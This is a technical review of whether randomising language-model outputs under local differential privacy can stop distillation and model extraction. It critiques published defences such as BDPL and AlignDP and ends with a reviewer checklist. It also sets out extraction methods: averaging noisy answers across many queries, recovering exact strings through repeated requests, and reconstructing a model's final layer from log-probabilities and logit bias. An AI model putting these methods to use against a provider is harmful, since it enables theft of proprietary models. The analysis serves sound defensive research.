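Some privacy methods rely on students being able to learn from noisy labels. PATE trains many teacher models on separate parts of a sensitive dataset and has them vote on the label for each new example. It then adds noise to the vote counts and trains a student on the winning labels. If 200 of 250 teachers vote for one label and 50 for another, noise of about 20 votes will rarely change the winner. The noise hides the effect of any one training record, which might change only one teacher's vote, but the student can still learn what most teachers agree on. Zhao and colleagues describe an adaptation of PATE for private labels. They also mention ALIBI, which uses Bayesian inference to turn randomised labels into probabilities, much as a distiller could do with suspicious tokens.

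In LDPKiT, the user rather than the provider of the API adds the LDP noise. The system, described in *Noisy Data Meets Privacy* (Li, Mehta and Lie, 2024), is for users who want to hide sensitive images from the company that classifies them. The user adds noise to each image before sending it, then trains a local model on the labels that come back. In an early test, Li, Mehta and Lie used 500 clothing photographs from Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, with ε = 2. The remote model labelled only 29.9% of the noisy images correctly. They then made 499 further noisy versions of each photograph, sent all 249,500 to the remote model and trained a smaller model on its labels. The smaller model classified 43.6% of the original images correctly.

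The further versions did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the user made them from images that were already noisy. The student was still more accurate than the answers the user could have got directly from the provider. But 43.6% is poor for a task with ten classes, and Li, Mehta and Lie say that their local models do not match the provider's. Noise on the inputs is also a different problem from noise on the answers. LDPKiT is therefore weaker evidence about the proposed defence than the experiments on randomised labels, though it supports the same conclusion.

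### Language models trained on corrupted reasoning

Language models can also learn from flawed examples, at least when the flaws leave most of the text intact. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, including its long chains of thought. They damaged the solutions in different ways, trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version, and averaged each copy's scores on four mathematics tests. For one version, they instead used a similar number of solutions that reached wrong answers.

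| Solutions used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

With 70% of the digits replaced, the student still got more than half of the improvement that correct solutions gave. Differences of a point or two mean little, because one of the four tests has only 30 questions and each moves the average by 0.8 points, but the large differences are clear. Wrong numbers did limited harm until no digit carried any information, whereas disordered reasoning removed the whole improvement or left the student worse than before.

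The digit experiment is k-ary randomised response with ten possible values. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one, the original digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 5.3, and its natural logarithm gives a privacy budget of about 1.7 per digit. By the effective sample size formula, the noisy digits were worth 9% as much as clean ones, but the student kept 55% of its improvement, presumably because it was mostly learning how to organise an argument.

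This does not show that the student could still learn if the same budget were applied to every token, because Li and colleagues did not change the words. With a budget of 1.7 per token and a vocabulary of 100,000, the true token would appear about once in 19,000 positions, and both the words and the order of the argument would be lost. Their results on shuffled and inserted steps suggest that noise strong enough to break up the reasoning would hurt a student badly. It would also make the answer useless to a customer who wanted to follow the argument.

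The score of 2.7 with all digits replaced shows that bad data can be worse than none, because a student that imitates random digits loses abilities it already had. A distiller who tested the student would notice this immediately and could discard the data, so it is a serious danger mainly to someone who trains on all the data without any checks.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) separated the reasoning from the final answer more cleanly. It paired questions with correct answers but gave some students demonstrably wrong reasoning. This did not consistently make their answers less accurate. However, the final answers these students saw were all correct, whereas the proposed defence would randomise the answers too. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a growing body of work that deliberately uses incorrect solutions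 as training material, including a method that mixes them with correct ones and with prompts to reflect on the error.

Deliberate changes to the reasoning can do much more harm. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a defence in which a model writes its reasoning normally, then rewrites it to be less useful for training a student. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a student based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% after training on the original reasoning and 8.6% after training on the rewritten version. Training on final answers alone gave 5.2%, so discarding the reasoning would not have avoided the damage. On the harder MATH problems, the same student's score fell less, from 15.4% to 8.2%.

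The privacy guarantee of LDP is provable because the noise is random, but that noise is also independent across examples, so it averages out as the student trains on more of them. Rewriting the answers can instead push every example in a direction that misleads the student, in which case more examples reinforce the error.

### Rare facts and exact strings

Averaging fails when there are too few reports, and rarer values need more of them. *RAPPOR* gives figures for ε = ln 3, using the version of its system in which every possible value has its own bit. Detecting a value that 1% of people report takes about a million reports, while a value that 0.1% report takes 100 million and one that 0.01% report takes 10 billion.

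The required number grows with the square of the rarity. In this version, a bit is 1 with probability 75% if the value is true and 50% if it isn't. A value with frequency p therefore adds 0.25pn to the expected count of 1s over n reports, while the random variation in that count is about 0.5√n. The signal divided by the variation is

0.5 · p · √n

For a value with frequency p = 1% and n = 1 million reports, this is 5. A value ten times rarer would take a hundred times as many reports to reach 5. The margin has to be this large because the analyst checks many candidate values at once, and some would pass a looser test by chance. Without noise, the 1% value would probably turn up within the first few hundred reports.

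*RAPPOR*'s rule of thumb is that N reports can reveal at most about √N/10 different values. For 16 million reports, that is 400 values, each with a frequency of at least 0.25%. Fewer values are detectable when a few common ones make up most of the reports. In *RAPPOR*'s simulation with a million reports and 100 values of unequal frequency, the analysis detected 47 values, two of them false positives. It found every value with a frequency above about 1% but missed most of the rest.

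A language model has learned many facts that come up much less often than once in 400 answers, such as the maximum dose of an uncommon drug or the arguments of a little-used software function. A distiller who sends a broad mixture of prompts may get one answer about each, and other answers don't help to correct it. At ε = ln 3, noise would protect such facts well. But the skills that Anthropic says the distillers wanted, such as coding and reasoning, appear in a large share of the answers.

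The protection is much weaker at the privacy budgets that readable text requires, and it depends on the distiller not knowing what to ask for. Suppose the teacher always gives the same 20-token string, such as a line of configuration code, and the provider keeps 90% of tokens correct. A customer who asks for the line once gets an intact copy only 12% of the time. A distiller can ask for it in five different ways and keep any token that appears in the same position at least twice, since two random tokens almost never match. This recovers the whole string about 99% of the time. If the provider keeps only 50% of tokens correct, 20 requests are enough.

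## Checking published claims that noise stops extraction

Independent noise tends to average out as a student trains, yet researchers have published two defences that they say stop model extraction by adding noise. BDPL randomises some of a classifier's answers, and *AlignDP* applies RAPPOR to language models. Both claims look weaker once you check what the stated ε covers, how the attackers in the experiments behaved and what the theorems bound. Noise is more likely to work against a different kind of extraction, in which an attacker calculates some of a model's parameters from precise scores.

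### Randomising answers near a decision boundary

A yes-or-no classifier divides its possible inputs into two regions, and the border between them is its decision boundary. Many extraction attacks concentrate their queries near this boundary, because labels from either side show where it runs. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, therefore proposed a "boundary differentially private layer" that randomises only the labels of inputs close to it. The layer handles each query in four steps:

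1. It looks for the input in a store of earlier noisy answers. If the input is there, it returns the stored label.
2. Otherwise, it runs the classifier on the input and on its neighbours, which differ from it by a distance Δ in one feature, up or down.
3. If any neighbour gets a different label, the input is in the "boundary-sensitive zone". The layer randomises the label, stores the result and returns it.
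4. If all the neighbours get the same label, the layer returns the true label.

With 113 features, as in one of the test datasets, step 2 can take 226 extra runs of the classifier. It also requires numeric inputs that the provider can nudge up or down. A provider might adapt the method to a content filter, but a chatbot's free-text answers have no single boundary of this kind.

The guarantee concerns pairs of inputs in the zone. If their true labels are y₁ and y₂ and the released labels are r₁ and r₂, then

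e^−ε ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | r₁, r₂] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | r₁, r₂] ≤ e^ε

At a small ε, someone who sees both released labels can't tell with any confidence whether the true labels match. The layer achieves this by keeping each true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

Zheng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone "no matter how many queries" they send. That doesn't follow, because the inequality covers only two answers. Every new input in the zone gets fresh noise, so the attacker can combine many answers to reduce its effect. At ε = 0.01, the setting in their main tests, the layer still returns the true label 53.5% of the time. A majority vote over the answers to nearly 1,100 different inputs with the same true label would be right 99% of the time. The store of earlier answers would not prevent this, because no input repeats. The attacker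 doesn't need to know which inputs share a true label, because a logistic regression with 113 features has only 114 numbers to fit, so training it pools the labels automatically.

The guarantee also depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. The proof treats the two true labels as independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If an attacker instead expects two neighbouring inputs to share a label nine times out of ten, the ratio in the inequality is already 9 before any answer arrives. The limit at ε = 0.01 is 1.01, so even answers chosen by coin toss would violate it. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, a longer version of the work by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, states the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the boundary in advance. Ordinary LDP needs no such assumption, because it compares the probabilities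 of outputs rather than beliefs about the secret.

### Converting BDPL's ε

BDPL's ε measures how well the noise hides whether two labels match, not how well it hides a single label. Noise in both labels makes a match harder to detect, so the noise on each one can be much weaker than the stated ε suggests. To find the equivalent ε for a single label, a reviewer can calculate p from the formula and then take ln(p/(1 − p)), the budget of binary randomised response. When BDPL's ε is small, the result is close to √(2ε).

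| BDPL's stated ε | True labels returned in the zone | Ordinary LDP budget per label | Clean labels that one noisy label is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53.5% | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 0.08 | 60.0% | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 0.64 | 77.8% | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 84.0% | 1.66 | 0.46 |

The last column uses the effective sample size for evenly split answers. A stated budget of 0.01 is thus an ordinary budget of about 0.14. That budget still adds a lot of noise, and the conversion doesn't show that BDPL is useless. But a provider comparing BDPL with another defence at "ε = 0.01" would be comparing budgets that differ by a factor of about 14.

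### How much BDPL reduced extraction

Zheng and colleagues used two datasets, one of mushrooms labelled poisonous or edible and one of adults labelled by whether they earned more than $50,000. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each, then attacked all four models with up to 20,000 queries. They measured success by the extraction rate, the share of test inputs on which the copy agreed with the original. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, BDPL lowered this rate by up to 12 percentage points. Utility, the share of answers that kept their true label, stayed above 80% for three of the four models.

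The extraction rate depended more on how many answers received noise than on how much noise each received. Widening the zone from Δ = 1/64 to Δ = 1/8, which adds noise to more answers, lowered the rate by up to 12 points. Cutting the privacy budget ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4 points, even though this reduces the signal in each noisy label by a factor of about 62. A provider could therefore advertise a much stronger privacy guarantee while barely changing what an attacker gets.

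The attack may explain some of this. It finds the boundary by repeatedly narrowing the interval between two inputs with different labels, so one false label can send it in the wrong direction. An attacker who knew about the noise could correct for it or choose queries differently, but the experiments tested BDPL only against an attack designed for clean labels.

The 12-point drop also applies only to inputs in the zone, where the layer adds all its noise. To compare BDPL with ordinary randomised labels, Zheng and colleagues adjusted the ordinary noise by trial and error until both defences gave almost the same overall extraction rate. BDPL then did 5 to 7 points better in the zone. Because the overall rates had been matched, this comparison shows that BDPL moves the copy's errors towards the boundary, but not that it makes the copy worse overall.

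They also report that the extraction rate levelled off, in most cases before 5,000 queries, and take this as a sign of "a theoretical upper bound" on extraction. The plateau doesn't prove such a bound, because one attack can stop improving when its method runs out of useful queries, while another may continue to improve. Xian and colleagues proved that a distiller with unlimited data can exactly recover a classifier as long as each true label remains more likely than the false one. BDPL satisfies that condition at every ε above zero.

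The longer version includes tests that are closer to distillation. Zheng and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and everyday objects, then copied the networks using unrelated photographs. BDPL lowered the extraction rate by only 1.5 points when the attacker chose photographs at random, and by 4 points for digits and 2.7 for objects when the attacker looked for photographs near the boundary. More than 90% of the labels kept their true value, so the defence did little harm to customers. A distiller who collects answers to ordinary coding questions is more like the random attacker, whom BDPL hardly affected.

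Zheng and colleagues argue that such small reductions can matter. In one test, an attacker needed 15,000 queries to raise the extraction rate from 90% to 97%. BDPL cancelled that gain while changing 11% of the labels, which they consider a good trade-off. It might be for a provider whose attackers can make only 20,000 queries. But for a distiller who collects 16 million answers, 15,000 queries are less than 0.1% of the total, and every customer would also receive the wrong labels.

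Their utility figures also raise a question about the premise that most normal queries lie far from the boundary. The longer version measures utility on ordinary test data. At ε = 0.01, the layer changes 46.5% of labels in the zone, so a utility of 80% implies that about 43% of the test inputs were in the zone, and a utility of 90% implies that more than a fifth were. Customers may also care most about inputs near the boundary, such as a comment that barely breaks a forum's rules.

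Another variant adds noise to every answer, with less noise farther from the boundary. This gave much better control over extraction. Cutting ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered the extraction rate by up to 25 points for a logistic regression and 15 for a neural network, but it also changed utility by 35 points. A smaller budget can therefore make a copy substantially worse when all answers are noisy, but every customer also receives those noisy answers.

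### Averaging the noise away

*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested BDPL against an attacker who repeats queries and averages the answers. The attacker sends each query a few times, then keeps repeating it until the average is precise enough. On four datasets with 5 to 112 features, the extracted models agreed with the originals on more than 80% of test inputs, close to the result with no defence. BDPL helped at first, but its effect faded as the number of repeats grew.

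This apparently direct refutation of "no matter how many queries" rests on a test with two weaknesses. First, Yan and colleagues set ε to 1, at which BDPL returns the true label 84% of the time, so a majority of nine independent answers would be right 99% of the time. At ε = 0.01, the same accuracy would take nearly 1,100 answers. Second, their description of BDPL omits its store of earlier answers, which would have made repetition useless.

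The experiment's result therefore applies only to a version of BDPL without memoisation, or to one that keeps a separate store for each of many cooperating accounts. It doesn't show that repetition defeats the full design. The weakness of that design is that different inputs can provide the same evidence.

Yan and colleagues also proposed a remedy. Instead of using a fixed budget, the provider estimates how much an attacker has already learned and adds more noise as the estimate rises. The estimate compares the queries and answers so far with the model's training data, and subtracts information that earlier queries had already obtained. If L is the estimated leakage so far and L_t is the most the provider will tolerate, the next answer gets a budget of

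ε_next = √( p(L_t − L) ), where p = 9ε² / (4L_t³)

The constant p makes the area under this curve equal to ε, the overall budget. If L_t = 10 and ε = 6.67, the first answer gets a budget of 1. The budget falls to 0.71 when half the tolerated leakage has occurred, to 0.32 at nine-tenths, and to zero at the limit, where the answer is a coin toss.

In their tests, this kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%, little better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. That is the strongest result against extraction in any of these experiments. The defence works because the provider eventually stops giving the attacker information. Like a privacy budget that ends in refusal, it acts as a quota, except that a customer who exceeds it receives bad answers without being told.

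As with any budget, it is hard to decide whose queries count. Separate estimates for each account fail when accounts cooperate, and Yan and colleagues say the service's own rules would have to deal with such collusion. A shared estimate lets the distiller's queries lower the quality of honest customers' answers. After 20,000 queries, the protected service's accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the budget and the tolerated leakage.

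The estimate can also lag behind the attack. In a test with a spam filter, the provider tolerated 60% extraction, but the monitor raised the alarm only when the attacker had sent each query 17 times. By then the attacker's model matched the original on 69.9% of test inputs. An earlier monitoring method took 36 sends per query to react, when the match had reached 89.9%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence mainly slows attacks rather than eliminating them, and that it works less well for models with many input features.

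### Noise on every output

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) presents an extraction method that selects a small number of informative queries from public data. In one test, the method used 1,070 news articles to copy a text classifier based on the language model BERT. The copy was 87% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the original.

They also added random noise to the outputs of a simpler model, a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits, at privacy budgets (ε) of 0.25, 2 and 8. They then copied the model using images from other collections as queries. With handwritten letters, the copy lost about 10% of its accuracy at budgets of 2 and 8, and much more at 0.25. With photographs of objects, the noise had almost no effect at 8, but the copy's accuracy fell steeply at 2 and 0.25. They conclude that output noise protects the model at small budgets but may not at larger ones.

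That is a fair reading of the results, but a provider also needs to know how accurate the noisy service was at each budget, which Karmakar and Basu do not report. If their ε is meant to hide the answer itself, and the ten digits are equally common, no randomiser could return the right digit more than 12.5% of the time at ε = 0.25, 45% at ε = 2 or 99.7% at ε = 8. The budget that clearly protected the model in both tests, ε = 0.25, would therefore have given customers answers barely better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time.

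Their ε may instead refer to one training record, since they present the noise as protection for the private training data. That would require much less noise, but the guarantee would not cover the model's ability. The stated ε also appears to cover only one answer. In their main test with letters, the attack used 1,863 queries, which at 0.25 each give a total ε of about 466.

### AlignDP's claim for language models

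The proposal closest to LDP on a language model's outputs is *AlignDP*, which Madhava Gaikwad of Microsoft presented at a workshop in December 2025. According to the abstract, the system makes models "un-distillable, un-finetunable, and un-editable by mechanism". Gaikwad contrasts it with watermarks and monitoring, which act only after knowledge has leaked.

AlignDP divides values into common and rare. In the simulations, a value is rare if it makes up less than 1% of the data. Common values go through RAPPOR. Rare values get a separate guarantee based on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework for statements that hold with high probability. A central aggregator collects the reports, corrects for the noise and tracks the total budget.

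In the formal model in *AlignDP*, the secrets are fields in users' log records, and the output is a set of statistics about those fields rather than an API's answers to prompts. A provider could use such a system to find out which features its customers use most. But a distiller collects the language model's answers, and nothing in the formal model adds noise to those. The abstract's claim about distillation therefore needs an argument that protecting the logs would also protect the answers. Gaikwad argues that clean distillation fails because the collected data would be noisy or absent, but this assumes that the distiller receives only the randomised records.

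If a provider applied the same randomiser to the answers, customers would get RAPPOR's unreadable lists of tokens.

#### The stated budget

*AlignDP* gives the budget for common values as

ε = ln( (1 − p)/p )

where p is the probability of flipping a bit. The simulation uses p = 0.25, which gives ln 3, or about 1.1. That is the budget for a single bit. If each of the 20 possible values has its own bit, two values differ in two bits, and the budget is 2 ln 3, or about 2.2.

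The appendix describes a different randomiser, k-ary randomised response with 20 possible values. By the paper's formula, it returns the true value with probability 0.75 + 0.25/20 = 76.25% and each false value with probability 0.25/20 = 1.25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 61, so the privacy budget is ln 61 = 4.1 per report. A reviewer who relied on the stated budget of 1.1 would think that one report could shift the odds between two values by at most a factor of 3, when it could shift them by a factor of 61. With 100,000 possible values and the same p of 0.75, the budget would be 12.6 per report.

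The noise hinders an analyst, or an attacker, relatively little. With 20 equally common values, 16 noisy reports give as much information as nine clean ones, so someone estimating the frequencies needs about 1.8 times as much data.

#### The guarantee for rare values

For a rare value with true frequency μ, a threshold α and n samples, *AlignDP* states that an observer can distinguish the value from other rare ones with probability at most

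δ = exp( −2n(α − μ)² )

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random samples is likely to stray from its expected value. It shows that a value with true frequency μ is unlikely to appear in more than a share α of the samples, so a rare value will probably still look rare. The inequality doesn't show whether someone can tell which rare value a user has.

The formula gives absurd results if it is read as a limit on how well an attacker can distinguish the values. In the simulation, α is 0.01 and each rare value has a frequency of 0.0025. With 1,000 samples, δ is 0.89, and with 100,000 it is about 0.000013. On this reading, collecting a hundred times as much data would make an attacker almost unable to distinguish the values, even though an attacker with 100,000 samples could discard 99,000 of them.

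The paper also contains two other versions of the formula, and the results can't all be correct for the same protection. The appendix sets the margin at α rather than α − μ, which gives 0.82 for 1,000 samples. Gaikwad then reports that exp(−n(α − μ)) fits the simulation better, and this gives 0.0006.

It is unclear how the mechanism handles a rare value. According to the main text, it outputs the value itself, which would reveal it completely, but according to the appendix, it releases only counts and bounds. If a rare value leads to no individual report while a common one always leads to a noisy report, the absence of a report reveals that the value is rare. No finite ε bounds this leak, as with a shortlist that depends on the secret. Calling the result "effective zero-ε local DP" is therefore wrong, since ε = 0 requires each output to have the same probability whatever the value is.

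For a language model, the 1% threshold would put almost all outputs in the rare group. At most 100 of the 100,000 tokens can each make up 1% or more of the text. Nearly all complete 500-token answers would also be rare, so a provider would have to withhold them or release them without noise.

#### The supposed ceiling on extraction

In *AlignDP*, Gaikwad simulated 1,000 users with ten fields of 20 possible values each, and an attacker who queries the system repeatedly. According to the main text, further queries do not improve the attacker's accuracy, which confirms "a fixed ceiling on extraction". The appendix reports rank correlations for common values, where 1 means the attacker ranked the values by frequency perfectly. The correlation rose from 0.85 with ten queries to 0.99 with 50, and stayed there with 100.

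The attacker's accuracy improved until it was almost perfect. It levelled off near 1 because it can't exceed 1, which would happen with or without a defence. In the same simulations, the squared error of the frequency estimates fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, as expected when an analyst corrects for independent noise. The paper's results therefore contradict its statement that accuracy "cannot improve beyond the designed privacy level" even with unlimited queries.

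The result for rare values is also hard to interpret as protection. The attacker's average error was 0.003 after one query and 0.001 after ten or more. A small error normally means an estimate is good, but Gaikwad treats it as a sign that the values remain hidden. Each rare value has a frequency of 0.0025, so an attacker who guessed that none of them ever occurred would have an error of 0.0025, which is worse than the simulated attacker's error after ten queries.

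Honest analysts seem to do worse than the attacker. Gaikwad presents a separate test with 10,000 samples, in which the rank correlation was 0.798, as evidence that the data remains useful. The two figures may cover different sets of values, since the attacker's includes only common ones. Even so, they don't support a claim that the noise stops attackers while leaving the statistics useful, because the analyst and the attacker make the same kind of estimate from the same reports.

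Gaikwad did not train a language model, collect answers from one or train a student, so the paper provides no evidence that AlignDP would prevent distillation. *AlignDP*, a short workshop paper, acknowledges several of these limits. It describes its simulation as a toy and notes that real vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens, not 20. It also warns that a fixed threshold would not suit language, where many harmless tokens are rare, and that two rare facts, such as a name and an address, can together identify a person even if each is protected separately.

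### Noise against the theft of parameters

Noise may do more against attacks that depend on precise numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used such an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width h of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is the length of the list of numbers the model passes to its final layer. They estimated that recovering one version's final layer would cost less than $2,000.

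A language model's final layer multiplies a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, by a fixed matrix to produce one logit for each token. A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a width of only a few thousand, so every set of logits it can produce is a combination of the same h patterns. Someone who obtains more than h complete sets can count the patterns to find the width. The same data also reveals the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The researchers knew of no API that returned complete sets of logits, but some returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) and let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens (logit bias). Customers could use these two features to reconstruct the logits with enough queries.

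Carlini and colleagues say that enough noise on the logits would prevent their attack, but warn that it could make the models less useful. They tested the effect on the attack by adding noise to logits they had already recovered from ada, babbage and GPT-2, then measuring how far the reconstructed matrix was from the one they had obtained without noise or, for GPT-2, from the true one. They assumed that repeating a prompt would give the same noise, as with memoisation. They did not measure how the noise affected the text. They also found that storing a model's numbers at lower precision, which has an effect similar to noise, did not hinder the attack. It found the width of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the same number of queries whether the model used 4 or 16 bits per number.

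Noise could plausibly stop this attack, which finds the width by looking for a sharp drop in size between the real patterns and the tiny ones caused by rounding. Noise makes the tiny patterns larger, and enough of it removes the drop. Training a student doesn't depend on that drop, and a copy of the teacher's coding ability remains useful even if its probabilities are slightly wrong. A level of noise that hides the final layer could therefore leave distillation almost unaffected.

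Google and OpenAI chose a simpler remedy, limiting customers' ability to use log-probabilities and logit bias in the same query. According to the researchers' summary page, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The attack remained possible, but Carlini and colleagues put its cost at about ten times higher without the combination. Providers that had never offered logit bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable.

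Some newer models still returned log-probabilities. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 of them from a single query to infer a model's number format. An API's log-probabilities are the model's logits minus a shared constant, and only some constants turn them back into values that a given format can store. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format for their logits, while Gemini 2.0 used a 32-bit one. A little noise in the last digits would probably defeat this test, but it would not hinder text-only distillation, which requires neither log-probabilities nor logit bias.

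### A checklist of recurring errors

A reviewer who reads a new claim that noise stops extraction can check for these mistakes:

1. The stated ε belongs to one bit or to a comparison between two answers. Calculate it again from the probabilities of the released outputs, using the two true values that differ most.
2. A theorem about one or two answers becomes a claim about any number of queries. Look for the number of queries in the theorem itself.
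3. The theorem limits the wrong event. Increase the number of samples in the formula and see whether the attacker absurdly gets worse.
4. The choice between noise, silence and a true answer depends on the secret. Check whether every possible output can occur for every possible secret.
5. The attacker in the experiment ignores the noise. Ask for a test in which the attacker knows how the defence works, corrects for it and varies the queries.
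6. An attack on the defence leaves out part of it, such as the stored answers. Critics' experiments need the same scrutiny as the designers'.
7. The authors treat a levelling curve as a permanent limit. Check how close it is to the highest possible score, and whether it also levels off without the defence.
8. The paper reports the attacker's losses without the customers', or measures the two on different inputs. Ask for both at the same ε, on the same kind of query.
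9. Evidence about classifiers, usage statistics or stolen parameters supports a claim about distilling a language model. Ask whether anyone trained a student on the protected answers.

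## Measuring what users lose and testing the defence on a student

A customer usually gets one answer, so they can't average out errors across many answers as a distiller can. A fair test of the defence therefore needs to score both the answers that customers receive and a student trained on those answers, at the same privacy budget. Arithmetic gives a good first estimate of the customers' loss, but measuring the student's score requires an experiment.

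### The chance that an answer arrives intact

K-ary randomised response keeps each token independently with probability t, so an n-token answer comes through unchanged with probability t^n. For a 500-token answer with t = 0.9, that probability is about 10^−23.

| True tokens kept | Wrong tokens per answer | Chance of an intact answer | ε per token | ε per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 10^−23 | 13.7 | 6,850 |
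| 99% | 5 | 0.7% | 16.1 | 8,050 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% | 18.4 | 9,200 |
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 90% | 20.0 | 10,000 |

A 90% chance of an intact answer therefore requires a privacy budget of about 20 per token, or 10,000 per answer. So little noise would hardly affect a distiller, because about 14.4 million of the 16 million answers would be unchanged and most of the others would contain a single random token.

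A customer who gets a broken answer could ask again, but with 99% of tokens kept, getting an intact copy would take about 150 attempts on average. Requesting three copies and taking a majority vote at each position would be quicker, and gives the right text about 86% of the time if the teacher's underlying answer stays the same. But the customer pays for three answers, and the method fails if the provider uses memoisation.

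### Code, proofs and tool calls

A random token does less harm in a paragraph of advice than in a program. A human reader can usually see that a word drawn at random from a list of 100,000 doesn't belong, and can often guess what it replaced. But one stray token can stop a program from compiling, and a proof checker rejects a proof with a single invalid step. In a tool call, a short command that a language model sends to another program, a wrong token can make the command fail or act on the wrong file.

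Long tasks make this worse. Suppose an AI agent makes 20 tool calls of 60 tokens each. If each token has a 99% chance of being kept, a single call is intact 55% of the time, but all 20 are intact only about once in 170,000 sessions. Even at a privacy budget of 20 per token, 22% of sessions would contain an error.

The customer could ask another language model to repair the noisy answer, but it would restore most of the grammar and struggle with the details that matter most, such as a dose, a file path or an account number. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) found a similar pattern after randomising the characters in emails and clinical notes. Language models recovered ordinary words much more often than sensitive personal details, which they recovered about as rarely as random words.

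A short classification answer can tolerate far more noise. The API that sorts emails into four departments needs an ε of only 3.3 to be right 90% of the time, about a three-thousandth of the budget that gives a 500-token answer the same chance of being intact. A misfiled email also does limited harm, since someone in the wrong department can forward it. A customer who only wants monthly totals can debias them. But the same simplicity also helps a distiller who wants to copy the classifier.

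### What LDP text looks like in practice

Experiments on private text rewriting show how readable the output of LDP methods is. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026), six published methods rewrote the same short product review. The reviewer had used the product once, found it helpful and didn't want the company to share their name or email address. At a stated ε of 1,000, the method of Utpala and colleagues changed only the review's capital letters. At ε = 10, it returned a string of unrelated words. Another method returned nothing at ε = 10, and a third produced "I am being used by Asos", a fluent sentence with a different meaning.

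These budgets cover different amounts of text. Utpala and colleagues count ε per token, so an ε of 1,000 adds up to more than 20,000 for this review. Two other methods, ADePT and DP-BART, count ε for the whole sentence, and their output was unrelated to the review even at 1,000. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) likewise says methods that protect a whole document need budgets of around 1,000 to produce meaningful output.

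Bad text can have causes other than noise. The paraphrasing method of Mattern and colleagues produced text unrelated to its source at every budget from 250 to 2,500. Li and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrasing model's training data, which made it favour certain phrases regardless of the source. DP-BART's output became less faithful when ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, although a larger ε means less noise. Experimenters therefore need to run the same software without the noise, to avoid mistaking a weak model's errors for the noise's effect.

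### A published test of nine other defences

No published experiment from 2026 or earlier appears to train a student language model on answers randomised under LDP. *JudgeStealer* (2026) reports that few defences for language models rely only on altering the output, because free text leaves little room for changes that don't harm its quality. The best template for an LDP experiment is *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), which tested nine other defence settings. It left out differential privacy and described the noise required as "impractically large for LLM text generation".

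The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts once each: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang stored the answers and applied every defence to the same set, so differences between students could not come from chance differences in the teacher's answers. Jiang then trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version and tested the students on MATH-500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval+ (164 programming tasks) and MT-Bench (80 conversations, which another language model marks out of ten). Jiang also ran the defended teacher on these tests to measure what customers would lose.

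Three settings used another model to paraphrase the answers with increasing freedom. Three more replaced a random share of the answers with deliberately wrong ones. The rest removed the reasoning or cut long answers short.

| Defence | Student: maths | Student: code | Student: chat | Teacher's maths score lost | Teacher's code score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – | – |
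| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 0% | 9.3% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0% | 9.9% |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 12.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% | 7.4% |
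| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% | 0% |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4.1% | 0% |

The maths and code scores each have a standard error of about two percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Paraphrasing barely reduced the student's performance, but it lowered the teacher's code score by about a tenth because the paraphraser sometimes renamed variables or broke the logic. Removing the reasoning cut the student's maths score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its coding.

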